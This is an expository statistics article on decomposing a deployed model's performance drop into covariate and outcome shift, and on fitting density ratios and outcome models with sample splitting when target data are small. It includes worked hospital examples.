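# Sample splitting and nuisance-function fitting in tests of performance differences with small target datasets

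## Comparing a model's performance on two datasets

A machine-learning model that predicts well on its developers' test data often predicts less well elsewhere. For example, a risk score developed at one hospital may make more mistakes when another hospital adopts it. There are two broad explanations. The new hospital may treat more patients whose outcomes are hard to predict anywhere, or patients with the same recorded data may fare differently there. Statistical methods for distinguishing these explanations compare the model's mistakes on the two sets of patients, and much of the difficulty comes from the new set being small.

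Hospitals commonly use predictive models trained on other hospitals' data. ASTP (2025), the US government's office for health technology policy, reported that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic records in 2024. Epic, a large vendor of such records, trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals and offers them to the rest. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 studies that tested these models at other hospitals. The performance measure was the AUROC, the probability that a model scores a patient who has the condition above one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. Epic had reported an AUROC interval of 0.76 to 0.83 for its original sepsis model, but the pooled AUROC from the external studies was 0.65. The newer version does better,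 but its performance still varies between sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, even though each had tuned the model on its own past patients.

A hospital that wants to check a model itself needs labelled cases (cases with known outcomes), and these can be slow to arrive. A 30-day readmission score, for example, takes 30 days to check. Outside medicine the wait can be longer. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, mention loan defaults, which a lender learns of months after the decision. Labels also cost money, as Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. With few labelled cases,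 estimates of performance can be imprecise. *Development and validation of a nomogram for predicting chest drainage* reports a model that predicts a complication of lung biopsy, with an AUROC of 0.786 at the first hospital and 0.683 at another. Only 34 of the roughly 400 patients at the second hospital had the complication, and the 95% interval for the AUROC there ran from 0.579 to 0.779. That interval is compatible with almost no fall in performance, and also with a fall most of the way to 0.5, the AUROC of random guessing.

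### Source, target and loss

The source is the dataset on which the analyst already knows how well the model performs, and the target is the new dataset, where its performance is in question. A loss, written ℓ, scores a single prediction, with higher values for worse ones. The simplest loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, which makes the average loss an error rate. E0[ℓ] stands for the average loss over the source population and E1[ℓ] for the average over the target population. The performance difference is E1[ℓ] − E0[ℓ], so a positive number means that the model does worse in the target. (The AUROC does not fit this scheme directly, because it scores pairs of patients and not single predictions.)

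Suppose there are only two kinds of case, routine and complex, with 10,000 cases in the source dataset and 400 in the target.

| Kind of case | Share of source | Error rate in source | Share of target | Error rate in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Complex | 20% | 30% | 50% | 40% |

Suppose also that these rates hold exactly, both in the samples and in the populations they were drawn from. The source loss is then 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14, and the target loss is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.25, so the performance difference is 0.11. The target loss is higher because complex cases are more common in the target and the model errs on them more often there than in the source.

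### Two terms

Write X for the features of a case: here just its kind, in practice age, diagnoses, test results and so on. Let Z0(x) be the expected loss in the source for cases with feature values x, and Z1(x) the expected loss in the target for the same values. In the example Z0(complex) is 0.30 and Z1(complex) is 0.40. Averaging the loss within each kind of case and then across the kinds gives the same result as averaging over all cases in one go, so E0[ℓ] = E0[Z0] and E1[ℓ] = E1[Z1]. Now add and subtract a mixed quantity, E1[Z0], which takes the source's expected loss for each kind of case and averages it over the target's mix of cases:

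E1[ℓ] − E0[ℓ] = (E1[Z0] − E0[Z0]) + E1[Z1 − Z0]

The bracketed term measures covariate shift (a covariate is a feature). Only the mix of cases changes in this term, while the expected loss for each kind of case stays as it was in the source. The remaining term measures outcome shift, the change in expected losses when the mix is held as it is in the target. These losses change because cases with the same features now have different outcomes. In the example, E1[Z0] = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20, so covariate shift accounts for 0.20 − 0.14 = 0.06 of the rise in loss, and outcome shift for 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05.

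These terms measure how much the shifts change the loss, not how large the shifts are. If the model had erred on 10% of both kinds of case in the source, the covariate term would have been zero even if the mix had changed from 80/20 to 50/50. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call such shifts benign and argue that a monitoring system should ignore them.

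Separating the covariate term from the outcome term matters because they call for different repairs. According to Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, the usual response to a large covariate term and a small outcome term is to retrain the model on source data reweighted to resemble the target. Otherwise the standard advice is to collect more target data and recalibrate. Some caution is needed, though, because X is only what the database records. Leest and colleagues describe a model that predicts which customers will cancel a subscription. A failed link between two tables sets many customers' activity counts to zero, so the recorded mix of customers changes although the customers themselves have not. The affected customers also cancel less often than truly inactive customers did, so the fault appears as an outcome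 shift too.

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a decomposition like this one in 1955. The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder followed in 1973, Oaxaca with a study of the wages of men and women. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) adapted the idea to prediction models, for analysts who have enough labelled target data to evaluate a model but not to train a new one. Feng and colleagues then developed confidence intervals for the terms and broke the terms down further by variable. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reframed the question as hypothesis tests about subgroups of cases. The identity above follows that paper's notation.

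### The order of replacement

The identity changes the mix first and the outcomes second, but the opposite order is equally valid. The intermediate value is then E0[Z1], the loss the source would have with the target's error rates, which is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.16. The total difference is still 0.11, but outcome shift now accounts for only 0.02 of it and covariate shift for 0.09, whereas the first order split it roughly equally. The 0.03 that moved is the product of the 30-percentage-point increase in complex cases and the 10-point increase in error on them. It depends on both changes and is counted under whichever comes second.

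The order can even reverse the sign of a term. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from intensive-care patients with a moderately raised heart rate, among whom men died more often than women by 3.5 percentage points. Using the women's relation between features and mortality, differences in condition at admission explained 2.1 points of that gap. Using the men's, the same differences explained −0.7 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. With two kinds of case, the sign reverses only if the kind that is harder in one dataset is easier in the other. If the target's error rate on complex cases were 5%, for example, moving to the target's mix would add 0.06 to the loss at source error rates and subtract 0.015 at target error rates.

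*Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) averages over the orders using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. In the example, this gives 0.075 for covariate shift and 0.035 for outcome shift. Quintero and colleagues object that the average hides the disagreement between orders when it matters most, which is when the signs differ, and they advise analysts to report both orders. They also doubt that either order is more natural for comparing two hospitals. For a model that has moved, however, changing the mix first is preferable for a practical reason. That order needs Z0, which the analyst can learn from 10,000 source cases, whereas the opposite order needs Z1, for which there are only 400 cases.

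### Why E1[Z0] needs an estimated function

The averages E0[ℓ] and E1[ℓ] are easy to estimate by scoring the predictions in each dataset and taking the mean. E1[Z0], the loss the target would have if its cases turned out as similar cases did in the source, cannot be estimated this way. Each target patient has one recorded outcome, which came about under the target's conditions, so collecting more target labels would not show how these patients would have fared at the source hospital.

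In the example, the analyst can read Z0 directly from the source data because it takes only two values, 0.10 and 0.30. The readmission data that Singh and colleagues use have 27 features, so few patients are likely to match on all of them. The analyst therefore has to estimate Z0 by regressing the loss on the features in the source, and then average the regression's predictions over the target cases. Alternatively, the analyst can reweight the source losses by the density ratio π(x), which is how much more common feature values x are in the target than in the source, but π is also unknown. Statisticians call Z0 and π nuisance functions because the analyst estimates them only to get the quantity of interest.

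Since E1[Z0] enters the two terms with opposite signs, an error in estimating it changes how the total is divided between them but not the total itself. An estimate of 0.22 instead of 0.20 would change the terms from 0.06 and 0.05 to 0.08 and 0.03. The total would still be 0.11, so checking it would not reveal the error.

If the target hospital treats transplant patients and the source hospital never did, the source data do not determine Z0 for those patients. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that an average like E1[Z0] is then arbitrary. With errors scored 0 or 1 and transplant patients making up a tenth of the target, E1[Z0] could lie anywhere in a range 0.10 wide, nearly as wide as the whole performance difference in the example. Cai and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing outcomes only over feature values common to both datasets,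 while Chen and Xia pair target cases mostly with nearby source cases. Both approaches estimate a somewhat different quantity from the outcome shift term defined above.

### Testing for a fall larger than a tolerance

The total of 0.11 is also an estimate from samples, and another 400 patients would have given a different figure. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from sample to sample. For an error rate p in n cases it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.0217 in the target and 0.0035 in the source. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, 0.0219. Nearly all of that comes from the target, so a larger source sample would hardly reduce it. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 0.067 to 0.153. Over many repeated samples, intervals built this way contain the true value about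 95% of the time.

A hypothesis test turns the same information into a decision. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis only if the data would be surprising were it true. Rejecting a true null is a Type I error, which here means a false alarm about a model that is performing acceptably. The analyst sets the probability of this error in advance, commonly at 5%. Power is the probability of rejecting a false null, which here means detecting a real problem. A low false-alarm rate is of little use without power, since a test that never rejects the null raises no false alarms but also misses every real problem.

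The obvious null, that performance is exactly the same in both datasets, is not very useful. No two hospitals are identical, and with enough data an analyst would reject it over a trivial difference. Podkopaev and Ramdas test instead whether the loss has risen by more than a tolerance, τ, that the user chooses:

H0: E1[ℓ] − E0[ℓ] ≤ τ

This null is one-sided because an improvement in performance is not a concern. Zhang and colleagues use the same form. In both papers, the data arrive as a stream, and the guarantee limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long monitoring continues. A single comparison of two fixed datasets only needs to limit the probability of a false alarm in one test.

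With τ = 0.05, the estimate in the example is 0.06 above the tolerance, or 2.7 standard errors. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.645, so the analyst rejects the null. If the true difference is 0.11, samples of this size lead to rejection about 86% of the time. With τ = 0.10, the estimate is above the tolerance by less than half a standard error, so the analyst cannot reject. This doesn't show that the true difference is within the tolerance, because the confidence interval extends to 0.153.

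The same kind of null works for a single term, for instance that outcome shift has added no more than τ, or E1[Z1 − Z0] ≤ τ. The standard error above is not enough for this test, because it applies to averages of observed losses. The outcome shift term also contains Z0, which the analyst has to fit, and the formula does not account for errors in the fit.

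## Fitting outcome models and density ratios

An outcome model such as Z0 is an ordinary regression on one dataset, and the density ratio π comes from an ordinary classifier trained on both datasets. The analyst fits them on a separate part of the data, because fitting and testing on the same cases can bias the test.

### Outcome models

Instead of regressing the loss on the features, Singh and colleagues regress the outcome and work out the loss afterwards. For an outcome that is either 0 or 1, the analyst uses the source data to estimate p̂0(1 | x), the probability that a case with features x has outcome 1, and takes p̂0(0 | x) to be the remainder. The hat marks an estimate. If f(x) is the prediction of the model under evaluation, the expected loss is the average over the two possible outcomes:

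Ẑ0(x) = ℓ(1, f(x)) × p̂0(1 | x) + ℓ(0, f(x)) × p̂0(0 | x)

Suppose the model predicts that a complex patient will not return to hospital within 30 days, and 30% of such patients in the source data do return. The loss is 1 with probability 0.30 and 0 otherwise, so Ẑ0 is 0.30. If the model had predicted a return, Ẑ0 would be 0.70. The same regression on target data gives Ẑ1.

This example also shows why it can help to model the outcome first and then calculate the expected loss. Two almost identical patients may fall on either side of the model's decision threshold, and their expected losses are then 0.30 and 0.70. With a direct regression of the loss, the analyst would have to estimate that jump from the data. With an outcome model, the analyst can calculate the jump exactly, because f is known, and has to estimate only the smoother outcome probability. For outcomes with many possible values,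 the direct regression is simpler because it involves estimating only the mean loss, not the whole distribution of outcomes.

### Density ratios from a classifier

With two kinds of case, the analyst can find π by dividing shares, which gives 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for complex cases. With 27 features, estimating each dataset's density and then dividing is much harder. Analysts usually pool the two datasets instead, label each case by the dataset it came from, and train a classifier to predict that label from the features alone. If c(x) is the classifier's probability that a case with features x comes from the target, the odds are c(x)/(1 − c(x)).

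These odds depend on the sizes of the datasets as well as on their mixes. If p0(x) and p1(x) are the densities of the features in the source and the target, the pooled data contain target and source cases with features x in the proportion n1p1(x) to n0p0(x). The true odds are therefore (n1/n0) × π(x), and rearranging gives

π(x) = (n0/n1) × c(x)/(1 − c(x))

In the example, the source has 8,000 routine and 2,000 complex cases, and the target has 200 of each. The odds that a case comes from the target are 200/8,000 = 0.025 for a routine case and 200/2,000 = 0.1 for a complex one. Multiplying these odds by the ratio of source to target sample size, 10,000/400 = 25, gives density ratios of 0.625 and 2.5. Reweighting the source losses by these ratios gives 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.30 = 0.20, which is E1[Z0].

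Without the factor of 25, the reweighted loss would be 0.008, and the outcome shift term would be 0.242 instead of 0.05. Singh and colleagues describe the ratio as the classifier's odds alone, in notation that gives both datasets the same size. *Domain Adaptation Optimized for Robustness in Mixture Populations* (Zhan, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) includes the sample-size factor explicitly. *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Lei, 2020) can omit it because it divides the weights by their sum, which cancels any constant factor.

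Another solution is to make the datasets equal in size by randomly subsampling the larger one, as Oda (2026) does in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*. In the example, this would discard 9,600 of the 10,000 source cases. Many classifiers can instead give the two datasets equal total weight during training. With either method, the odds already equal π, so an analyst who still multiplies by n0/n1 corrects for the difference in dataset size twice.

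### Which functions a small target sample damages

The functions differ in the data they need. The table includes the subgroup detector h, a fitted rule that marks the cases where performance seems to have fallen most.

| Function | Data needed to fit it | Available in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Z0, source outcome model | Labelled source cases | 10,000 |
| π, density ratio | Features from both datasets, no outcomes | 10,000 source, 400 target |
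| Z1, target outcome model | Labelled target cases | 400 |
| h, detector for outcome shift | Labelled target cases and a fitted Z0 | 400 |

A small target sample does most harm to Z1 and the detector. Even if the analyst used every case for fitting, the standard error for complex cases would be 0.035 for Z1, from 200 cases, against 0.010 for Z0, from 2,000. The detector marks cases in which Ẑ1 − Ẑ0 exceeds the tolerance, so errors in Ẑ1 carry over to it. Singh and colleagues also describe a version that skips Ẑ1 and regresses the target losses, less Ẑ0 and τ, on the features, but that regression uses the same 400 labels. (A detector for covariate shift needs only Z0 and π, and so no target labels.)

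The outcome shift term for the target as a whole does not require Z1. Since E1[Z1] = E1[ℓ], the analyst can average the observed target losses and subtract the average of Ẑ0 over the target cases. This method requires target labels to compute the estimate but not to fit any function. A shortage of target cases directly reduces the precision of only one function used in such a test, π. In the example, π is 2.5 for complex cases, with a standard error of about 0.13.

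Unlabelled target cases can reduce that error. A patient discharged last week has no 30-day outcome yet, but the classifier for π needs only the patient's features. Fitting the classifier with 10,000 target patients, 9,600 of them unlabelled, would reduce the standard error of π for complex cases from 0.13 to about 0.06. The factor n0/n1 would then be 1, because n1 has to count every target case used to fit the classifier. The standard error of Z1 would stay at 0.035. The unlabelled patients must come from the same population as the labelled ones. If they arrived during a winter surge and the labelled ones in summer, the ratio would reflect the wrong mix of patients.

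Hu and Lei suggest dividing the data this way for their test of whether cases with the same features have the same distribution of outcomes in both datasets. They train one classifier on features alone, which gives π, and another on features and outcomes. Dividing one classifier's density ratio by the other's gives a score for how much more typical an outcome is of one dataset than of the other, given the features. They then rank each held-out target case by this score within a batch of source cases, using π to weight the ranks. If outcomes have not shifted, the weighted ranks are uniform between 0 and 1. An error in π can make them non-uniform and cause false alarms, whereas a poor score only reduces power. Hu and Lei therefore propose fitting π on plentiful unlabelled target cases and keeping the labelled ones for the classifier that needs outcomes.

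Zhan and colleagues make better use of a small target sample by assuming that the target population is a mixture, in unknown proportions, of the populations behind their several source datasets. Suppose the 10,000 source cases came from two hospitals, one with 10% complex cases and the other with 60%. A target with 50% complex cases would then be one part the first hospital to four parts the second. The analyst uses the large source samples to learn how the hospitals' patients differ, and needs the target features only to estimate the mixing proportions, here a single number. This helps little with two kinds of case but a lot with 27 features. With only one source hospital, however, the assumption rules out covariate shift.

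Zhan and colleagues also prove that if the mixture covers outcomes as well as features, the target's outcome model follows from the source data without any target labels. This stronger assumption is useful for building a prediction model, which is their purpose, but unsuitable for testing outcome shift, because it implies that the target's outcomes are a mixture of those at the source hospitals. The weaker assumption, about features alone, does not restrict the target's outcomes in this way, though it biases π if it is wrong.

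### Overlap and exploding ratios

The ratio π is finite only if every kind of case in the target also occurs in the source, a condition called overlap. Singh and colleagues assume overlap to prove that their covariate shift tests are valid. Estimates can also be unstable when overlap nearly fails. Suppose 20 of the 400 target patients had transplants but only 2 of the 10,000 source patients did. The odds for a transplant patient are 10, and π is 250. A single model error on those two source patients would raise the reweighted estimate of E1[Z0] by 250/10,000 = 0.025, half the size of the outcome shift term in the example.

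One measure of the damage is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With the example's weights of 0.625 and 2.5, it is 6,400, so reweighting makes the 10,000 source cases about as informative as 6,400 unweighted ones. Adding the two transplant patients lowers it to about 720. Bordino and Berrett (2025), in *Density Ratio Permutation Tests*, cite this loss as their reason for not resampling one dataset to resemble the other. They instead shuffle cases between the datasets with probabilities that depend on the density ratio.

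Outcome models do not remove the difficulty. With only two transplant patients in the source, a regression's value of Z0 for such patients is mostly extrapolated from other patients, and it may be wrong even if it is stable.

A common remedy for extreme ratios is clipping, which replaces values beyond a limit with the limit. Singh and colleagues clip the classifier's probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, which limits the odds to between about 0.001 and 999. The protection this gives depends on the sample sizes. After multiplication by 25, π can still range from 0.025 to about 25,000, and one source case with a weight of 25,000 would outweigh all the others together. The transplant patients' probability of 0.91 is well inside the limits.

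The lower limit causes a different problem when the target is a tiny part of the pooled data. For a case that is equally common in both datasets, π is 1 and the classifier's probability is the target's share of the pooled cases, n1/(n0 + n1). This share is 3.8% in the example and 47% in Singh and colleagues' readmission data, so a lower limit of 0.001 doesn't affect such cases in either. When the share is below 0.1%, the limit affects even these cases.

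Suppose the source had 1,000,000 cases in the same 80/20 mix and the target still had 400. The correct probabilities would be about 0.00025 for routine cases and just under 0.001 for complex ones. Clipping raises both to 0.001, and multiplying the odds by 2,500 gives both groups a density ratio of about 2.5. Because the weights are all equal, the normalised reweighted source loss equals the ordinary source loss, 0.14. The covariate shift term becomes zero, and the whole performance difference of 0.11 looks like outcome shift.

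The analyst can avoid this by clipping π itself, after multiplying by n0/n1, or by balancing the datasets before training the classifier. In their simulations, Hu and Lei drop cases with ratios outside the range from 1/100 to 100. Any limit that changes the ratios also makes the estimate describe a slightly different population. With a cap of 100, for example, the two transplant patients would stand for 2% of the target instead of the true 5%, though the estimate would vary less from sample to sample.

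### Comparing only where both datasets have cases

Cai and colleagues change the population deliberately. Their method, DISDE, compares outcomes over a shared distribution whose density is proportional to

p0(x)p1(x) / (p0(x) + p1(x))

The shared distribution has low density wherever either dataset has few cases. The analyst imitates it by weighting each source case in proportion to p1/(p0 + p1) and each target case in proportion to p0/(p0 + p1). Both weights come from the same kind of classifier, after an adjustment for unequal sample sizes, and both lie between 0 and 1 before normalisation. A source transplant patient, whose density ratio was 250, has a weight of almost 1, and a target transplant patient has a weight of about 0.004.

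In the original example, without transplant patients, the shared distribution is 68% routine and 32% complex. DISDE splits the performance difference into three steps:

| Step | Average loss | Change |
|---|---|---|
| From the source mix to the shared mix, at source error rates | 0.140 to 0.163 | 0.023 |
| From source to target error rates, on the shared mix | 0.163 to 0.195 | 0.032 |
| From the shared mix to the target mix, at target error rates | 0.195 to 0.250 | 0.055 |

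Outcome shift is now 0.032 instead of 0.05, because the error rate rose only for complex cases, which make up 32% of the shared mix but 50% of the target. With a tolerance of 0.04, the same hospital would exceed the limit under one definition but not the other. A hospital that wants to know how much changed outcomes are harming its own patients needs the 0.05 figure, provided overlap is good enough to estimate it.

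Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on census data in which they knew the cause of the shift. They trained a model to predict employment using only people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. Accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points, and DISDE assigned nearly all of the fall to the last step and almost none to outcome shift. This is correct here, but the last step is harder to interpret when the cause is unknown, because it uses target error rates for people the source lacks. Those rates cannot distinguish people who are hard to predict anywhere from people whose outcomes differ in the target.

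Cai and colleagues also consider other shared distributions, including one that keeps only cases whose ratio lies within set limits. They prefer their own formula because it doesn't require choosing limits, and they report that their qualitative conclusions depended little on which shared distribution they used. Every version fails if there are no common cases.

Oda's method has a related limitation. It measures outcome shift by how much better a classifier identifies which dataset a case came from when given the outcome as well as the features. If the features alone nearly identify the dataset, adding the outcome can improve the classifier only slightly, even if outcomes have changed a lot. Oda therefore treats a small measured shift between well-separated datasets as inconclusive.

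### Choosing and calibrating the models

The analyst must also choose a type of model and its settings, such as tree depth in a random forest. Singh and colleagues set aside half of each dataset for fitting and make this choice by cross-validation using only that half. Cross-validation divides the fitting cases into several parts, trains each candidate on all but one part, scores it on the remaining part, and repeats this until every part has been used for scoring. The candidates are logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting for the outcome models, and logistic regression and a calibrated random forest for the density ratio.

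Bach, Schacht and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Tuning for Causal Inference with Double Machine Learning*, illustrate how much the settings can matter for a causal estimate that also depends on two nuisance functions. They simulated 100 cases with 200 variables and varied how strongly each function's regression shrank its coefficients. The final estimate had smaller errors and more reliable confidence intervals when both regressions predicted well, but good predictions from only one were not enough.

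Accuracy is a poor criterion for density-ratio models. In the example, a classifier that labels every case "source" is right 96% of the time. The ideal classifier does no better, because even a complex case has odds of only 0.1 of coming from the target. Log loss, the average of −log(probability assigned to the correct dataset), is a better criterion because it rewards accurate probabilities. Default settings are also worth checking. Oda found that a popular implementation of gradient boosting by default stops training early when it has more than 10,000 cases, which erased a subtle outcome signal.

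Cross-validation selects the model that predicts best, which may not give the best estimate of a performance difference. Cai and colleagues advise undersmoothing, which means fitting the classifier somewhat more closely to the data than is best for prediction. The extra noise largely averages out over many cases, while the bias from too much smoothing does not. They add that no reliable automatic way to choose the amount of undersmoothing is well known. The advice matters most for methods like theirs, which use the fitted ratio without then correcting for its errors.

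The classifier's probabilities should also be calibrated, so that about 9% of the cases given a probability of 0.09 come from the target. The correct probability for a complex case in the example is 0.091. A classifier that gave 0.13 would be off by only four percentage points, but π would be 3.7 instead of 2.5. Random forests often give poorly calibrated probabilities. The usual fix is to fit a simple curve from the forest's scores to the observed frequencies, using fitting cases that the forest did not train on.

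Hu and Lei's simulations show that an inaccurate density ratio can make a test reject far too often. In one simulation, outcomes had not shifted, so a test at the 5% level should have rejected about 5% of the time. With batches of five source cases, the test rejected between 4% and 6% of the time when the ratios came from logistic regression. When they came from an uncalibrated random forest, it rejected 10% of the time with 200 target cases and 78% with 5,000. Logistic regression matched the way the data were simulated, but a neural network also kept the rejection rate close to 5%. The forest-based test's rejection rate returned to about 5% when Hu and Lei gave it the true π, so the excess rejections came from error in the fitted ratio.

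More data made the false alarms worse because the test's precision improved faster than the accuracy of the forest's density ratio, so the remaining error in the ratio looked increasingly like a real shift. Between 200 and 5,000 target cases, the error in the forest's weights fell by about a third, while the standard error of the test's average rank fell by about three quarters.

Calibration alone is not sufficient either. A classifier that gives every case in the example a probability of 3.8% is perfectly calibrated, yet its ratio is 1 everywhere. The analyst can detect this error by comparing the reweighted source features with the target's. With the correct ratios, complex cases make up 0.2 × 2.5 = 50% of the reweighted source, as they do in the target, but with a ratio of 1 they remain at 20%. This check doesn't require outcomes, so the analyst can also use unlabelled target cases.

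## Why the test needs data not used for fitting

The fitted functions will contain some error whatever model the analyst chooses. How much this error harms the test depends on which cases the analyst uses for it. Cases used to fit a function also shape its errors, so if the analyst reuses those cases in the test, the errors are not independent of the test data.

### Three parts of the error

The estimates in these tests are averages of scores, one per case. For the outcome shift term, the score of a target case is its observed loss minus the loss expected at the source, ℓ − Z0(x). Write f for this score when Z0 is known exactly and f̂ for the version with the fitted Ẑ0. Let E[f] be the average over the target population and Ê[f] the average over the n cases in the test. The analyst wants E[f], which is 0.05 in the example, but can only compute Ê[f̂]. The gap between them splits exactly into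 three parts:

Ê[f̂] − E[f] = (Ê − E)[f] + (Ê − E)[f̂ − f] + E[f̂ − f]

(Ê − E)[f] means Ê[f] − E[f], and E averages over the population, treating the fitted f̂ as fixed. Expanding the right-hand side confirms the identity, because every term except Ê[f̂] and E[f] cancels.

- (Ê − E)[f] is ordinary sampling noise, which would be present even if the analyst knew Z0.
- (Ê − E)[f̂ − f] is the difference between the average fitting error in the test cases and in the population. It can be called the reuse term, because it does serious harm mainly when the analyst fits and tests on the same cases.
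- E[f̂ − f] is the average fitting error itself, which splitting the data does not remove and which needs a separate correction.

*Semiparametric Doubly Robust Targeted Double Machine Learning* (Kennedy, 2022) and *On the use of cross-fitting in causal machine learning with correlated units* (Balkus, Laith and Hejazi, 2026) divide the error in the same way and call the reuse term the "empirical process term".

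Suppose the analyst tests on 200 of the 400 target cases, and 110 of the 200 happen to be complex. Suppose Ẑ0 is correct for routine cases but is 0.34 instead of 0.30 for complex ones, which makes the score 0.04 too low for every complex case. Half the population is complex, so the average fitting error is −0.020. Among the test cases, the average is 0.55 × (−0.04) = −0.022, so the reuse term is −0.002. If sampling noise adds 0.010, the estimate is 0.050 + 0.010 − 0.002 − 0.020 = 0.038.

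### Why held-out cases solve the problem

Suppose the 200 test cases were not used for fitting. Once the fitting is finished, f̂ − f is a fixed function that does not depend on the test cases. In the example, it is −0.04 for any complex case and 0 for any routine one. The test cases are random draws from the population, so the expected value of their average error is the population's average error. The reuse term is the difference between those two averages, so its mean is zero.

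The variance of an average of n independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by n, and a variance is never larger than the corresponding mean square. Hence

variance of the reuse term ≤ E[(f̂ − f)²] / n

In the example, the mean squared fitting error is 0.5 × 0.04² = 0.0008, so with 200 test cases the standard deviation of the reuse term is at most 0.002. The standard deviation of the sampling noise is 0.029, more than 14 times as large.

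Kennedy's proof uses little more than these two steps. It makes no assumption about how the analyst obtained the function, so it covers a neural network as well as a logistic regression. A bad model increases the average fitting error, but the reuse term still has mean zero. As the data grow, the reuse term also becomes negligible relative to sampling noise, provided that the fitting error shrinks towards zero.

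Both steps fail when the test reuses cases from fitting. Changing the loss of one test case now changes f̂, so f̂ − f is no longer fixed. The errors tend to be related to the cases' own outcomes, and their average over these cases may differ from the population average, even in expectation. The errors also depend on one another, so dividing by n gives the wrong variance. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, call the result overfitting bias or own-observation bias.

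Suppose a simple outcome model predicts a case's loss as the average loss of the m training cases in the same group. Each training case then makes up 1/m of its own prediction and pulls it towards its own loss. If σ² is the variance of the loss within the group, the expected squared residual is σ²(1 − 1/m) for a training case and σ²(1 + 1/m) for a new one. It is therefore about 8% higher for new cases than for training cases with groups of 25, and 50% higher with groups of 5. The trees in a random forest often end in groups that small.

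A test for outcome shift needs to split both the source and target datasets, as Singh and colleagues do. The simple average of ℓ − Ẑ0(x) over the target avoids reuse without splitting, because Z0 comes from source cases and the scores come from target cases. But the correction for average fitting error also uses the source cases' losses, the density ratio depends on features from both datasets, and the subgroup detector depends on the target's losses.

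### A model with no residuals

At the extreme, a model can reproduce its training losses exactly. One such model predicts that each case has the same loss as the most similar source case. In the training data, the most similar source case is the case itself (if no two cases have identical features), so every residual ℓ − Ẑ0(x) is zero.

This disables the correction for average fitting error. The correction averages the source residuals, weighted by π to match the target's mix of cases, and adds the result to the estimate of E1[Z0]. Suppose the model's predictions for the target average 0.23 when the true E1[Z0] is 0.20. With the correct π, the weighted residuals of held-out source cases average −0.03 in expectation, which brings the estimate back to 0.20. But the weighted residuals of the training cases average zero for any π, so the estimate stays at 0.23 and outcome shift appears to be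 0.02 instead of 0.05.

Most models memorise their data less completely, but they can still have this problem to a lesser degree. *DR-Learners for Generalizing CATEs from a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) gives the same reason for splitting in a related causal problem: residuals from the training data may be too small for the correction to work as intended. Small residuals can also make the standard error too small, because the analyst computes it from the spread of the scores, so the test may be overconfident as well as biased.

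### The worst of 20 subgroups

Reusing data for fitting and testing can also make performance appear to have dropped when it has not. Suppose a different target dataset has 500 cases in 20 subgroups of 25, and the expected loss in every subgroup is 0.2, as in the source. Each subgroup should have about 5 errors, but some will have more by chance. The worst of the 20 has nearly 9 on average, an error rate of 0.36, so it appears 16 percentage points worse than the source.

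An analyst who picks this subgroup and tests it on the same 25 cases will often raise a false alarm. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null of no increase at nine or more errors, and at least one subgroup has that many in 62% of such datasets. If the analyst instead tests 25 fresh cases from the chosen subgroup, the expected number of errors is again 5, and the test rejects about 5% of the time. Every subgroup's true change is zero, so the choice of subgroup causes no fitting error on average, and all of the 16 points come, on average, from reusing the same cases.

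The apparent fall grows with the number of subgroups and shrinks with their size. It would be about 22 points with 100 subgroups of 25, but only 1.5 points with 20 subgroups of 2,500. A small target sample is therefore especially prone to this error, and a flexible detector increases the error because it can choose among far more than 20 subgroups.

### The older solution: limits on complexity

Statisticians have long had another way to control the reuse term, which is to restrict the models. The analyst doesn't know in advance which function the fitting will produce, but may know that it will belong to some class of functions, G. The reuse term can then be no larger than the worst case over the whole class:

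|(Ê − E)[f̂ − f]| ≤ the largest value of |(Ê − E)[g − f]| for any g in G

If G is simple enough, this bound is small for functions close to f, and the analyst can fit and test on the same data. The usual requirement is a Donsker condition, which limits the entropy of G. Entropy here is the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate every member of G to a given accuracy.

Many traditional models meet the condition. Kennedy's examples include smooth parametric models and bounded monotone functions. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) gives another example, functions with more than half as many bounded derivatives as there are features. With the 27 features in the readmission data, a function would need at least 14 bounded derivatives, which is hard to justify for a relation between diagnoses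 and outcomes.

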